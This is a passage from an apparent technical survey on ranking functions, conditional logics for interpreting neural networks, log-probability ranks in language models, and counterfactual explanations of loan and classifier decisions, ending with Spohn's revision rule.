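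The order of the four rows shows how far each kind of applicant is from the unit's clearest case for approval, not which applicants the bank should expect to see. If the rows were numbered from 0 to 3 and used as a ranking function for what the world is like, the result would be absurd, because the system would believe that an applicant has a clean record merely because the unit favours clean records. To represent which applicants to expect, a designer would have to add a ranking of the inputs, for instance by keeping the rule that applicants normally have no earlier default.

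### The proposition and its conditions

Giordano and Theseider Dupré prove that the recorded activations, which describe what the network does, agree with the weighted conditionals, which describe how it is built. The ordering of the inputs by activation is a model of the knowledge base, meaning that it matches the ordering by score for every concept. A unit's score for an input is the weighted sum that the unit computes, so the two orderings coincide if the activation function always increases with that sum.

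The proposition requires every unit's activation function to be strictly increasing and to have values above 0 and no higher than 1. The lower bound matters because the definition gives an input with zero activation a score of minus infinity, whatever its weighted sum. The sigmoid meets both conditions, but ReLU, another common activation function, meets neither because it outputs 0 for every negative sum and has no upper limit.

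A weaker version of the result covers functions with values from 0 to 1 that never decrease but may have flat stretches. With these functions, an input with a higher activation still has a higher score, but two inputs with different scores may have the same activation.

The knowledge base contains the network's weights but not its activation function. If a designer replaced the sigmoid in the "approve" unit with a steeper curve, the activations would change but the four applicants would stay in the same order. The conditionals that follow from the knowledge base therefore hold for a family of networks with the same weights. However, the knowledge base does not determine whether an applicant clears a cut-off such as 0.5, because that depends on the activation function.

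*A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2023) closes this gap with a stricter definition of a model, φ-coherence, which requires each degree of membership to equal the activation function φ applied to the score. The paper proves that the network's behaviour on any set of inputs is a φ-coherent model of its knowledge base, and that every φ-coherent model describes the network's behaviour on some set of inputs.

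They also examine whether the conditionals that follow from such a knowledge base obey the standard laws for reasoning with "normally", which Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor set out. With a suitable choice of fuzzy logic, which assigns statements degrees of truth, the basic laws hold, but Rational Monotonicity does not. This law allows a reasoner who accepts "if A then normally C" to accept "if A and B then normally C", unless they also accept "if A then normally not B". It is the counterpart of the AGM postulate Subexpansion, and the conditionals of any ranking function satisfy it. A network's knowledge base may therefore yield a set of conditionals that no ranking function could produce, and a theory of revision built on ranks would not apply directly to such a set.

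The method does better than System Z⁺ on another point. System Z⁺ could not derive that a past defaulter normally has a bank account. *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* (2021) reports that giving each concept its own ordering avoids this kind of blocked inheritance.

### Checking trained networks

In *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022) tested the method on two small trained networks. They used *answer set programming*, in which a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them. Their program rounds each activation to the nearest multiple of 1/n, because related logics with continuous degrees are undecidable (no algorithm can answer every question in them). To check "typical instances of C are D", the solver finds the cases where C has its highest degree and tests whether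 D holds in all of them.

The networks were trained on the MONK's problems, an old set of benchmarks in which a program learns to pick out robots that satisfy a hidden rule. Each robot's six features, such as head shape and jacket colour, become 17 yes-or-no inputs. In problem 1, the robot must have a red jacket or a head and body of the same shape. In problem 3, it must either have a red jacket and hold a sword, or have neither a blue jacket nor an octagonal body.

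| Network | Hidden units | Conditional | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 3 | Typical accepted robots satisfy the rule | Verified for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9 |
| Problem 1 | 3 | The same, without the case where head and body are both octagonal | Does not follow |
| Problem 1 | 3 | The same, without the red jacket | Does not follow |
| Problem 3 | 2 | Typical accepted robots satisfy the rule | Verified for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9 |
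| Problem 3 | 2 | Typical rejected robots violate the rule | Does not follow for n = 1, follows for n = 5 |

Verifying the first conditional took less than 10 seconds for every n. The solver also found conditionals for the first network's unlabelled hidden units. For instance, the robots that activate the first hidden unit most strongly have a red jacket or have neither a round head nor a round body. Giordano and Theseider Dupré had noted that the meaning of hidden units is usually unknown, and conditionals like this one begin to explain it.

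The last row of the table shows that auditing a network this way can miss errors. The training data for problem 3 contained errors, and the trained network rejects some robots that satisfy the rule. With n = 1, every rejected robot counts as typical, so the mistakes show up. With n = 5, only the robots with the highest rounded degree of rejection count as typical. The conditional then comes out true, presumably because the network rejects the misjudged robots less strongly and they no longer count as typical. A bank that verified "typical rejected applicants are bad risks" in this way could still be rejecting applicants who are good risks.

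These experiments show that the method works on networks small enough to check by other means. The six features allow only 432 different robots, so a short program could run the network on each of them. For larger networks, the time the logical check takes becomes important. Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023), in *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*, show that n + 1 calls to a solver are always enough. Up to n calls find the highest degree that the concept reaches, and one more looks for a counterexample at that degree. Each call may still take exponential time in the worst case. They also prove that the problem is complete for its complexity class, which makes a fundamentally faster method unlikely. Their new programs handle much larger search spaces than the 2022 program could, but Alviano and colleagues tested them on artificial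 knowledge bases, not on trained networks.

Alviano and colleagues returned to trained networks, using classifiers that recognise basic emotions and are considerably larger than those in earlier experiments. They combined *model checking* with *entailment*. Model checking tests a conditional only on the inputs recorded from the network, and takes time polynomial in the size of the recorded data. Entailment covers every possible input, but requires the computation just described. For example, model checking "typical happy faces show raised cheeks" on a thousand photographs shows only whether the conditional holds for those photographs.

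Later work has extended the logic. *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (2024) adds time, an extension Giordano and Theseider Dupré had suggested for describing a network before its activations settle. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) combines an ordinary answer set program with weighted conditionals and checks typicality statements across all the program's answer sets. In principle, the same check could then use both strict rules from a human expert and weighted conditionals.

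### Orderings from other kinds of network

*From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) also derives typicality orderings from distances in self-organising maps, instead of from activations. These maps are grids of units that learn to place similar inputs close together. An input is more typical of "horse" the closer it lies to the units that represent horses, relative to how precisely the map represents that category. The ordering again supports conditionals about typical horses. For multilayer perceptrons, though, a further result is that the network itself amounts to a list of weighted conditionals.

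An ordering can also be too coarse for revision. Surprising information rules out the most plausible cases, so the ordering has to distinguish among the less plausible ones. With a hard threshold instead of the sigmoid, the "approve" unit would output 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. Only the applicant with a steady income and no past default would activate it, and the other three would tie at 0. Someone who assumed that an approved applicant was of the first kind, and then learned of a past default, would have no basis for expecting a steady income. With the sigmoid, the ordering still separates the two remaining kinds of applicant.

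### Ranks from a language model's log-probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and developers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities. Goldszmidt and Pearl read ranks as orders of magnitude of probability, which suggests a way to rank a model's answers. The most probable answer gets rank 0, and every other answer's rank is the number of factors of ten by which it is less probable, rounded to the nearest whole number.

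Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and "Melbourne" 0.004. Canberra is about 11 times as probable as Sydney and 225 times as probable as Melbourne, so their ranks are 0, 1 and 2. If no other answer has a rank below 1, the model believes with firmness 1 that the capital is Canberra.

Rewording the question can change these ranks. If "Which city is Australia's capital?" produced 0.93 for Canberra and 0.02 for Sydney, Sydney's rank would rise from 1 to 2, although the question means the same thing. Because ranks are rounded, even a tiny change in probability can move an answer across the border between ranks 1 and 2, which lies at a ratio of about 32. A larger change could put Sydney first and reverse the belief. A reasoner whose beliefs depend on phrasing in this way violates the principle behind the Extensionality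 postulate, that only content should matter.

One cautious remedy is to ask the question in several wordings and give each answer the lowest rank it receives in any of them. The result is again a ranking function. It supports a belief only if every wording does, and with the lowest firmness that any wording gives. In the example, the model would believe "Canberra" with firmness 1. However, one badly phrased question can remove a belief that all the others support.

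The wording of an answer also affects its rank. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "The capital is Canberra" may get a much higher rank than "Canberra" alone. The rank then partly measures how unusual the sentence is, not how strongly the model disbelieves it. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem because all the answers can be single letters, but the order of the options may then affect the ranks.

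Developers who see only the text a model produces face a different difficulty, because they have to estimate probabilities by sampling many times. An answer with a probability of 0.004 has about a 67% chance of never appearing in 100 samples. Treating it as impossible would give it infinite rank when its rank should be 2. A rank of 5 would take hundreds of thousands of samples to estimate. High ranks are therefore the hardest to measure, although they determine what a reasoner believes after a surprise.

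*Temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples, is less of a problem. For a one-token answer, doubling the temperature halves the logarithm of every probability ratio. Before rounding, this halves all the ranks without changing their order, which is a change of unit like the one Huber allows. Developers would still have to fix the temperature before comparing ranks from two models.

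### When an internal state counts as a belief

An ordering or a set of ranks may describe a network accurately without describing beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation in a language model. It should be mostly correct about matters the model is in a position to know (*accuracy*), respect the logical relations between sentences (*coherence*), work the same way across subjects (*uniformity*), and help produce the model's behavior (*use*). These criteria are also a reasonable test for smaller networks.

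Unit activations meet the criterion of use best. In a multilayer perceptron, one layer affects the next only through its activations, so they certainly help produce the output. Their accuracy depends on what the unit represents. The output unit for MONK's problem 1 classified robots with 100% accuracy, but the "approve" unit represents a decision, so there is no separate fact to check it against. If the bank had trained the unit to predict repayment, it could compare the activations with what borrowers later did.

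Coherence is harder for them. Giordano and Theseider Dupré suggest that an activation can be read either as a degree of membership or as a degree of belief, meaning a subjective probability. The difference matters for the applicant with no steady income and no past default, whose activation is 0.50. In the fuzzy logic of the later experiments, "not approve" also has degree 0.50, and a conjunction takes the lower of its two degrees, so "approve and not approve" is true to degree 0.50. This may be tolerable for membership in a vague category, but not for belief, because a contradiction has probability 0 and infinite rank. A network trained on a single task also gives little opportunity to test uniformity.

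Ranks derived from log-probabilities would need different tests, for accuracy, uniformity and coherence. Accuracy is easy to measure on questions with known answers. To test uniformity, a developer could check whether beliefs of firmness 2 are wrong about as often in geography as in medicine. To test coherence, the developer would have to ask the model related questions separately. If it answers "yes" to both "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", no ranking function that treats the two as incompatible can represent both answers as beliefs. The developer could also ask the model about B on the supposition that A, and compare the result with the conditional rank of B given A.

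A model's probabilities for the possible answers to a question determine which answer it gives, but the model need not use them when it answers other questions. For example, a model might rank Canberra first when asked for the capital of Australia and still tell a tourist who wants to see the federal parliament to go to Sydney.

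## Explaining a decision with a conditional

When a bank rejects a loan application, it can explain the decision with a conditional, such as "If you had not defaulted before, we would have approved the loan". To judge this conditional, one has to imagine a situation without the default and decide what else stays the same. What stays the same depends on similarity to the actual world in Lewis's theory of conditionals and on a reasoner's beliefs in the Ramsey test, and the two can give opposite answers about the same applicant.

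### Lewis conditionals and the Ramsey test

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis arranged possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with more similar worlds in smaller spheres. A *Lewis conditional*, "if A were true, B would be true", is true when B holds in the closest worlds where A holds. Suppose nobody struck a certain dry match. "If someone had struck it, it would have lit" is true because in the closest worlds where someone strikes the match, it is still dry and so lights. Worlds where someone soaks the match first differ more from the actual one, so they lie further out.

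Similarity is measured from a particular world, so each world has its own set of spheres. Whether a Lewis conditional is true at a world depends on the facts of that world, not on anyone's beliefs.

The Ramsey test states when a reasoner accepts a conditional, not when the conditional is true. In a footnote to a 1929 essay, Frank Ramsey wrote that two people who argue about "if p, will q?" while in doubt about p are adding p hypothetically to what they know and arguing on that basis about q. Belief revision theorists turned this into the rule that a reasoner accepts "if A then B" exactly when revising its beliefs K by A would lead it to accept B (B ∈ K ∗ A). Because the rule uses revision instead of simple addition, it also covers suppositions that the reasoner disbelieves.

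A ranking function yields spheres like those Grove used for revision. Sphere n contains every world of rank n or lower. In the loan example, sphere 0 contains only the world where the applicant has no previous default and repays. The smallest sphere containing a world with a default is sphere 2, and the applicant does not repay in that world, so the system accepts "if d then ¬r". The spheres are centred on what the system believes. If the real applicant has defaulted before and will repay, the actual world lies only in the outermost sphere. The system has one set of spheres, whereas Lewis's theory has one for each world.

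### Two questions about an earlier default

The loan system believes that an applicant has never defaulted and will repay. A user might ask what the system would conclude if it learned of an earlier default. This is a question about evidence, which we can answer with the Ramsey test. The user might also ask whether the applicant would still repay if they had defaulted before. Answering that requires a Lewis conditional, because the question is about the applicant.

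Each question corresponds to a different operation on probabilities. *Conditioning* on d discards the worlds without a default and scales up the rest in proportion. *Imaging* on d, which Lewis introduced in 1976, moves the probability of each world to the closest world in which d is true. The table uses the probabilities from earlier, with ε = 0.1, and closeness is the number of features two worlds share.

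| Possible world | Before | After conditioning on d | After imaging on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier default, will repay | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| No earlier default, will not repay | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier default, will not repay | 0.009 | 0.909 | 0.099 |
| Earlier default, will repay | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.901 |

The probability of repayment is about 0.09 after conditioning on the default and about 0.90 after imaging on it. Conditioning treats the default as evidence of how reliable the applicant is, and most applicants with a default do not repay. Imaging changes only the applicant's record, so a reliable applicant stays reliable.

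The accuracy of the 0.90 figure depends on how closeness is measured. If a default makes later repayment harder, for instance because debt collectors take part of the borrower's wages, the closest world with a default may be one where a formerly reliable applicant fails to repay. In that case, counting shared features would give the wrong answer.

The result also depends on the rule for moving probability. Rens and Meyer (2018), in *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging*, point out that Lewis's version needs a unique closest world for every starting world. Gärdenfors relaxed this by allowing a world's probability to be divided among several equally close worlds. Rens and Meyer generalise further, so that every world contributes probability to every world compatible with the new information, but contributes less the further away it is. With one of their weightings, 1/(distance +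 1), the probability of repayment in the loan example is about 0.58.

Imaging also gives an answer when a reasoner assigns q a probability of 1, in which case conditioning on ¬q would require dividing by zero. In an example from Rens and Meyer, a reasoner gives "q and r" a probability of 0.3 and "q and ¬r" a probability of 0.7. Imaging on ¬q moves the 0.3 to "¬q and r" and the 0.7 to "¬q and ¬r". According to Rens and Meyer, it is still unresolved whether imaging is a kind of revision or of update. Gärdenfors called it a general method of revision, while Katsuno, Mendelzon and others regard it as the probabilistic form of update.

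### Learning and supposing

In *Supposing versus learning*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno draws a related distinction between supposing that a sentence is true and learning that it is. In his example, a friend, Bob, has complained for years about his house, mostly about the long commute. Bob makes an offer on one of three houses, and the narrator assumes it is house A, the nearest to Bob's work. If the narrator merely supposes that Bob did not choose A, the narrator can still believe that Bob cares most about distance, and conclude that he chose B, the next nearest. If the narrator learns that Bob did not choose A, the narrator has reason to doubt that belief. Perhaps size mattered too, and Bob chose house C.

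Bonanno's explanation is that people can suppose something without explaining how it came to be true, but when they learn something that contradicts a belief, they need to explain why the belief was wrong. A bank officer who supposes that an applicant once defaulted can still trust the rest of the credit file, but one who learns of a default that the file does not mention has a reason to doubt its other entries. Bonanno cites some evidence that people treat the two differently. In a 2012 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, supposing something changed people's other probability judgements less than learning it did.

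The distinction between supposing and learning differs slightly from the one between Lewis conditionals and the Ramsey test. In a case from Stalnaker, someone believes that Private Jones is a coward, that a certain general sends only brave men into battle, and that the general is an excellent judge of character. This person believes that Jones would run away if he were sent into battle, but would conclude that Jones is brave on learning that the general had sent him. Stalnaker takes "he would run away" to describe a causal disposition of Jones. Bonanno thinks both conditionals express the speaker's beliefs, the first on supposing that Jones is sent into battle and the second after learning that he was.

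Bonanno also argues that AGM theory can be read as a theory of supposition, in which a reasoner's revised beliefs K ∗ A contain B when the reasoner believes that if A were true, B would be true. More exactly, for every world the reasoner considers possible, B must be true in the closest worlds where A is true. The Success postulate then only requires the reasoner to believe that if A were true, A would be true, which is uncontroversial. The objection that the postulate makes a reasoner trust every input therefore no longer applies.

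But the reading limits what "closest" can mean. Vacuity then requires that if someone considers A possible and believes that B is true if A is, she also believes that B would be true if A were. Measuring closeness by counting shared features violates this in the earlier example of the book and the magazine. The agent knows that exactly one of them is on the table, so she believes that if there is a book, there is no magazine. But if there is only a magazine, the closest world with a book has both. To satisfy Vacuity, closeness has to depend partly on what she believes, which makes it rather different from Lewis's similarity between worlds.

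A system that revises with one ranking function gives the same answer whether its user asks it to suppose something or reports it as a fact. For news of a default to cast doubt on other entries in the credit file, the system's designers would have to add something, such as a rank for "the credit file is unreliable".

### The nearest input with a different decision

Researchers who explain classifiers have borrowed Lewis's idea of the closest world more than the Ramsey test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. For example, a lender could tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 a year that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. A program finds such a statement by searching for the input nearest to the person's own that produces the desired output:

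arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's data, f is the trained classifier, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The λ term penalises inputs x′ whose output differs from y′, and d(x, x′) penalises inputs far from x. The program solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, because the search can get stuck at an input that is only locally best.

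Suppose the bank approves an applicant when the "approve" unit from the previous section has an activation of at least 0.5. For an applicant with a steady income and a past default, the activation is 0.27. Removing the income lowers it to 0.05, and removing the default raises it to 0.88. The nearest approved input is therefore the same applicant without the default, which supports the explanation "If you had not defaulted before, we would have approved the loan".

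Wachter and colleagues model their explanations on a condition from the theory of knowledge, "If q were false, S would not believe p", with the classifier as S. They note that such a statement describes only what S believes and need not reflect any causal connection in the world. An explanation of the bank's decision therefore does not answer the question about repayment. It also keeps all other inputs fixed, so it does not tell applicants what else would change if they raised their income.

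*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) turns the idea into a logic. Its worlds are the possible inputs to a classifier with yes-or-no features, and the similarity of two inputs is the number of features on which they agree. A conditional is true for an input if its consequent holds in all the most similar inputs that satisfy its antecedent. Liu and Lorini show that, with finitely many features, this conditional meets all the conditions of VC, one of the logics Lewis developed for counterfactuals.

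Their example is Alice, a woman with a job who rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or own property, so it rejects her. The logic separates several explanations of this decision:

- An *abductive explanation* is a smallest set of her features that guarantees the decision whatever the others are. Hers is that she is not male and owns no property.
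- A *contrastive explanation* is a smallest set of features whose change would alter the decision. She has two, her gender and her lack of property, because changing either one is enough.
- A *counterfactual explanation* requires only that the decision would differ if certain features were different.

Every contrastive explanation is also a counterfactual one, but a counterfactual explanation can include unnecessary changes, such as changing two features when changing one is enough. Liu and Lorini also define a decision as biased when changing only protected features, such as gender, can alter it. They prove that this happens exactly when the decision has a contrastive explanation consisting only of protected features. Alice's rejection is biased in this sense. Their logic assumes complete knowledge of the classifier, and they did not test it on trained models.

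### Scoring necessity and sufficiency

A single nearest input does not show how often a feature makes a difference. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, presented a system named LEWIS, after the philosopher, that estimates this. For an attribute X with a better value x and a worse value x′, it computes two main scores:

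- The *necessity score* is the probability that someone who has x and was approved would have been rejected with x′ instead.
- The *sufficiency score* is the probability that someone who has x′ and was rejected would have been approved with x instead.

Suppose a bank approves 90% of applicants with a clean record and 30% of those with an earlier default, that the two groups are otherwise alike, and that a default never helps anyone. Then 30% of applicants would be approved with either record, 10% would be rejected with either, and the outcome for the other 60% depends on the record. The necessity score of a clean record is 60/90, or 0.67, and its sufficiency score is 60/70, or 0.86. LEWIS also reports the probability that an applicant would be approved with a clean record and rejected with a default, which is 0.60 here.

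In principle, the calculation follows Judea Pearl's three-step procedure. The first step is to update the probabilities of a person's unobserved circumstances given the known facts, the second is to change the attribute, and the third is to work out the resulting decision. The update is conditioning and the change is a supposition, so the scores combine both.

Pearl's procedure needs a complete causal model, which banks rarely have. Galhotra and colleagues prove that a causal diagram, showing only which attributes influence which, is enough to bound the scores using past data. They can compute exact scores if the diagram also shows which attributes to adjust for and the algorithm is monotone, meaning that a better value of an attribute never turns an approval into a rejection. Unlike the formula of Wachter and colleagues, LEWIS accounts for how a change in one attribute affects others, so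 it can detect the influence of an attribute that isn't an input to the algorithm, such as income when the algorithm uses distance from competing shops as a stand-in.

Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on four real datasets and one synthetic one, mostly with random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Account status and credit history have near-perfect sufficiency and low necessity |
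| Adult | 48,000 | Income above $50,000 | Age has high necessity and low sufficiency |
| COMPAS | 5,200 | Reoffending within two years | The number of earlier crimes has the highest score |
| Drug consumption | 1,886 | When a person took magic mushrooms, if ever | Country has high necessity and sufficiency |
| Synthetic credit data | 10,000 | Credit score from 0 to 1 | Estimated scores are close to the true ones |

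Only the synthetic data had known correct answers. For the real datasets, Galhotra and colleagues judged the scores by whether they agreed with intuition and earlier studies, which is weak evidence, since a plausible explanation can still misdescribe a model. In the synthetic data, age and sex affected the credit score only through account status and savings. LEWIS detected this indirect influence, but SHAP, a widely used method that scores how much each input contributes to a prediction, gave both attributes scores near 0. Those scores are reasonable as measures of direct influence, but someone relying on them to audit the system for discrimination by proxy would miss the problem.

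When the researchers made the effect of age non-monotone, the scores stayed within 5% of the truth as long as their measure of the monotonicity violation was below 0.25. LEWIS can also search for the easiest changes that would give a rejected person a high chance of approval. For 1,000 synthetic rejections with a target probability of 0.9, it always found the easiest changes that met the target. The researchers did not test in these experiments how well LEWIS works when the causal diagram is wrong.

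Later work relaxes some of LEWIS's requirements and extends its scores to other kinds of explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) applies LEWIS to credit rating, using methods that infer causal relations from data. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses the same form of contrastive sentence for human-level concepts, and treats changes to fewer variables as smaller. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) defines necessity and sufficiency for stretches of a time series, and *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines them for whole regions of inputs.

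The word "sufficient" has different meanings in this literature. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a sufficient reason is a feature value that would change the decision, such as a higher income for a rejected applicant. In *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), it is a set of features that keeps the decision the same with at least a chosen probability. A bank that promised applicants "sufficient reasons" could therefore be offering a way to reverse a rejection or a proof that certain facts made the rejection unavoidable.

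*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that these scores do not account for which causal path was active in a particular case. In its example, a failed check has blocked the path by which an applicant's credit would normally affect the decision. The score for credit still reflects what would happen if credit were different and the failed check were not held fixed. It can therefore attribute some responsibility for the decision to credit, which could not have influenced it.

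### How much the distance decides

The main objection to nearest-input explanations is that the developer's choice of distance measure determines the explanation. Wachter and colleagues' own experiment provides evidence for this. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. They then searched for the nearest input with an average predicted grade, using three measures of distance. The table shows the results for three of their five students, with race restricted to the two values in the data.

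| Student's own data | Squared distance | Squared distance, adjusted for each feature's spread | Absolute distance, adjusted for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 3.1, test 39.0, white | Grades 1.5, test 38.4 | Grades 3.0, test 34.0 | Test 34.0 |
| Grades 3.3, test 28.0, black | Grades 5.3, test 28.9, white | Grades 3.4, test 33.4, white | Test 33.5, white |
| Grades 2.7, test 18.3, white | Grades 8.4, test 20.6 | Grades 2.9, test 34.1 | Test 34.9 |

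With plain squared distance, the explanations mostly change grades, because grades vary over a much smaller range than test scores and even a large relative change in them adds little to the distance. One student would need a grade average of 8.4, although American averages normally stop at about 4. The other two measures put nearly all the change into the test score. Wachter and colleagues prefer the absolute distance because it tends to give explanations that change few features and are therefore easier to understand.

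They reply to the objection by recommending several different explanations for each decision, chosen according to what matters in the case, such as which features the person can change. They add that philosophers have long debated how to measure distance between worlds without reaching agreement. Several explanations are harder to manipulate than one, but whoever selects them can still leave out the embarrassing ones.

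A stronger reply is that all the explanations in the table can be true together. "With these grades, this test score and this race, the prediction would be average" specifies the whole input, so anyone can check it by running the network, without measuring distance. Here distance is used only to choose which of many true conditionals to report. Distance affects whether a conditional is true when the antecedent leaves part of the input open. For example, the truth of "If Alice had been male or a property owner, the bank would have accepted her" depends on whether she keeps her job in the closest cases where she is male or a property owner.

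Some conclusions also hold under any distance that adds up differences feature by feature. Every explanation for the black student includes a change of race, so the prediction must depend on race. If it did not, changing race back would give a nearer input with the same result, and the input in the explanation would not have been the nearest. Wachter and colleagues stress that an explanation that leaves out race does not show that the network's predictions are independent of race. The explanations for the white students never mention race, although the same network made their predictions.

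Liu and Lorini measure distance by counting features, so the result depends on how the designer divides up the data. If a form replaces one question about income with three yes-or-no questions, a change in income may count as three steps instead of one. LEWIS computes its scores without a distance between inputs, but its causal diagram influences the result in a similar way. Either way, users can assess an explanation only if the bank discloses the distance or the diagram behind it.

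### Conditionals in a list of beliefs

Two theorems from the 1970s and 1980s show that conditionals cannot in general be treated like a system's other beliefs, even if the system displays both in one list. For example, a system that can evaluate conditionals might list "the applicant will repay" beside "if there was an earlier default, the applicant will not repay".

Lewis proved his *triviality result* in 1976. Assume that "if A then B" is a proposition, written A → B, whose probability always equals the conditional probability P(B|A). Assume that this stays true after the reasoner conditions on new information, and that "A and B" and "A and not B" both have a probability above 0. Then:

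1. P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) · P(B) + P(A → B | ¬B) · P(¬B), by the law of total probability.
2. P(A → B | B) = P(B | A & B) = 1, by the assumption applied after learning B.
3. P(A → B | ¬B) = P(B | A & ¬B) = 0, by the assumption applied after learning ¬B.
4. So P(B|A) = P(A → B) = 1 · P(B) + 0 · P(¬B) = P(B).

A would therefore make no difference to the probability of B. In the loan example, with d for A and r for B, 0.09 would equal 0.90. A display therefore cannot consistently list "if d then r" as a proposition with a probability of 0.09 and keep treating it that way as the system learns. It can still give 0.09 as the probability of repayment among applicants with an earlier default, because that relates two propositions without adding a third.

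A Lewis conditional, by contrast, is a proposition. If we measure the closeness of worlds by the features they share, "if there had been a default, the applicant would repay" is true in exactly the two worlds where the applicant repays. Its probability is therefore 0.90, which is also the probability of repayment after imaging on d. The system can list the conditional as a belief, provided that readers don't take it as a forecast for applicants who have defaulted.

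In 1986, Gärdenfors proved an *impossibility theorem* about outright belief. No revision operation can satisfy Success, Consistency, Vacuity and the Ramsey test if belief sets contain the conditionals that the reasoner accepts and some belief set leaves open at least three mutually incompatible possibilities. The loan system meets the second condition if its beliefs leave open whether an applicant is employed, self-employed or retired, and it treats these as incompatible.

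- If it adds "employed or self-employed" to its beliefs, it would conclude "self-employed" on learning "self-employed or retired". By the Ramsey test, its belief set now contains "if self-employed or retired, then self-employed".
- If it adds "employed or retired" instead, its belief set contains "if self-employed or retired, then retired", for the same reason.
- If it adds "employed", both of the weaker statements follow, and its belief set contains everything that either of them would have produced, including both conditionals. On learning "self-employed or retired", it would have to believe that the applicant is both, which violates Consistency.

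The problem arises because the system treats conditionals like facts when it adds a belief. For example, a system that learns that an applicant is employed should give up the conditional "if the applicant is self-employed or retired, then the applicant is self-employed", although nothing it has learned contradicts it. The theorem therefore implies that a system cannot both store accepted conditionals in its belief set and protect them with the AGM postulates.

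The usual solution is to keep conditionals out of the belief set and let the epistemic state determine which ones the reasoner accepts. The loan system already works this way. Some theorists instead restrict Vacuity to factual beliefs, while others weaken the Ramsey test or treat it as a rule about when to assert a conditional. Under any of these approaches, the system should display conditionals separately from factual beliefs and recompute the conditionals after each revision. Keeping conditionals out of the belief set also means that a user who wants to correct one needs a special operation for revising by a conditional.

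### Suppositions the system would hardly ever believe

A system may need conditionals whose antecedents no ordinary evidence would make it accept. A bank might want its system to keep believing that its payment records are genuine whatever a few callers claim, but also to work out what would follow if they were forged. With ordinary ranks, if forgery has a finite rank, enough reports will make the system accept it. An infinite rank prevents this, but it puts all the impossible worlds at the same level, so the system cannot order them to evaluate the conditional.

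*Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision* (Hunter, 2016) solves this by using many infinite ranks. The whole numbers are followed by the infinite ordinals ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then by ω · 2, ω · 2 + 1 and so on. Each series forms a level with its own ordering of worlds, and every world on a higher level is infinitely less plausible than those on lower levels. A sentence is *nearly counterfactual* if no evidence of finite strength can make the reasoner believe it.

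In Hunter's example, a dog owner gives "my dog is overweight" rank 10 and "my dog can fly" rank ω. Each report has strength 2, so five reports that the dog is overweight lower the first rank to 0. Hunter counts this as convincing the owner, but "my dog is not overweight" then also has rank 0, so strict belief would take a sixth report. No finite number of reports makes the owner believe that the dog can fly.

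The owner can still accept "if your dog can fly, it has hollow bones". At first, a flying dog with ordinary bones has rank ω and one with hollow bones has rank ω + 1. Revising by the conditional reverses their order and leaves the rank of every world without flying dogs unchanged. The owner's beliefs about real dogs stay the same, but given overwhelming evidence of flying dogs, the owner would now expect them to have hollow bones.

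The Ramsey test needs a qualification here. An owner who accepts the conditional and then hears one weak report of a flying dog will believe neither that the dog can fly nor that it has hollow bones. Hunter proves a modified version, in which the owner comes to believe the consequent if the evidence for the antecedent is strong enough to reach its level. This version departs from the Success postulate, since the owner can reject a report.

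Hunter calls the work a preliminary exploration. He acknowledges that his rule can erase distinctions among the worlds on the level it changes. He suggests that a rule by Kern-Isberner for revising by conditionals might preserve these distinctions if applied separately to each level.

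## Revising ranks once and repeatedly

The loan system starts out believing that an applicant has never defaulted and will repay. If it learns of a default, it needs new ranks as well as new beliefs, because it will use those ranks to revise its beliefs the next time it learns something. Spohn's rule supplies both by taking a ranking function, a proposition and a degree of firmness, and returning another complete ranking function, so the system can apply the rule again.

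### Spohn's rule

To revise by A with firmness n, the system shifts all the worlds where A is true down by the same amount, until the lowest has rank 0. It shifts the worlds where A is false so that their lowest has rank n:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true in w

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬A) + n, if A is false in w

Suppose the bank finds a record of an earlier default, and the system should believe it with firmness 2. The two worlds with a default have ranks 2 and 3, so both move down by 2. The two worlds without one have ranks 0 and 1, so both move up by 2.

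| Possible world | At the start | After revising by d, firmness 2 | After revising back by ¬d, firmness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier default, will repay | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No earlier default, will not repay | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier default, will not repay | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier default, will repay | 3 | 1 | 3 |

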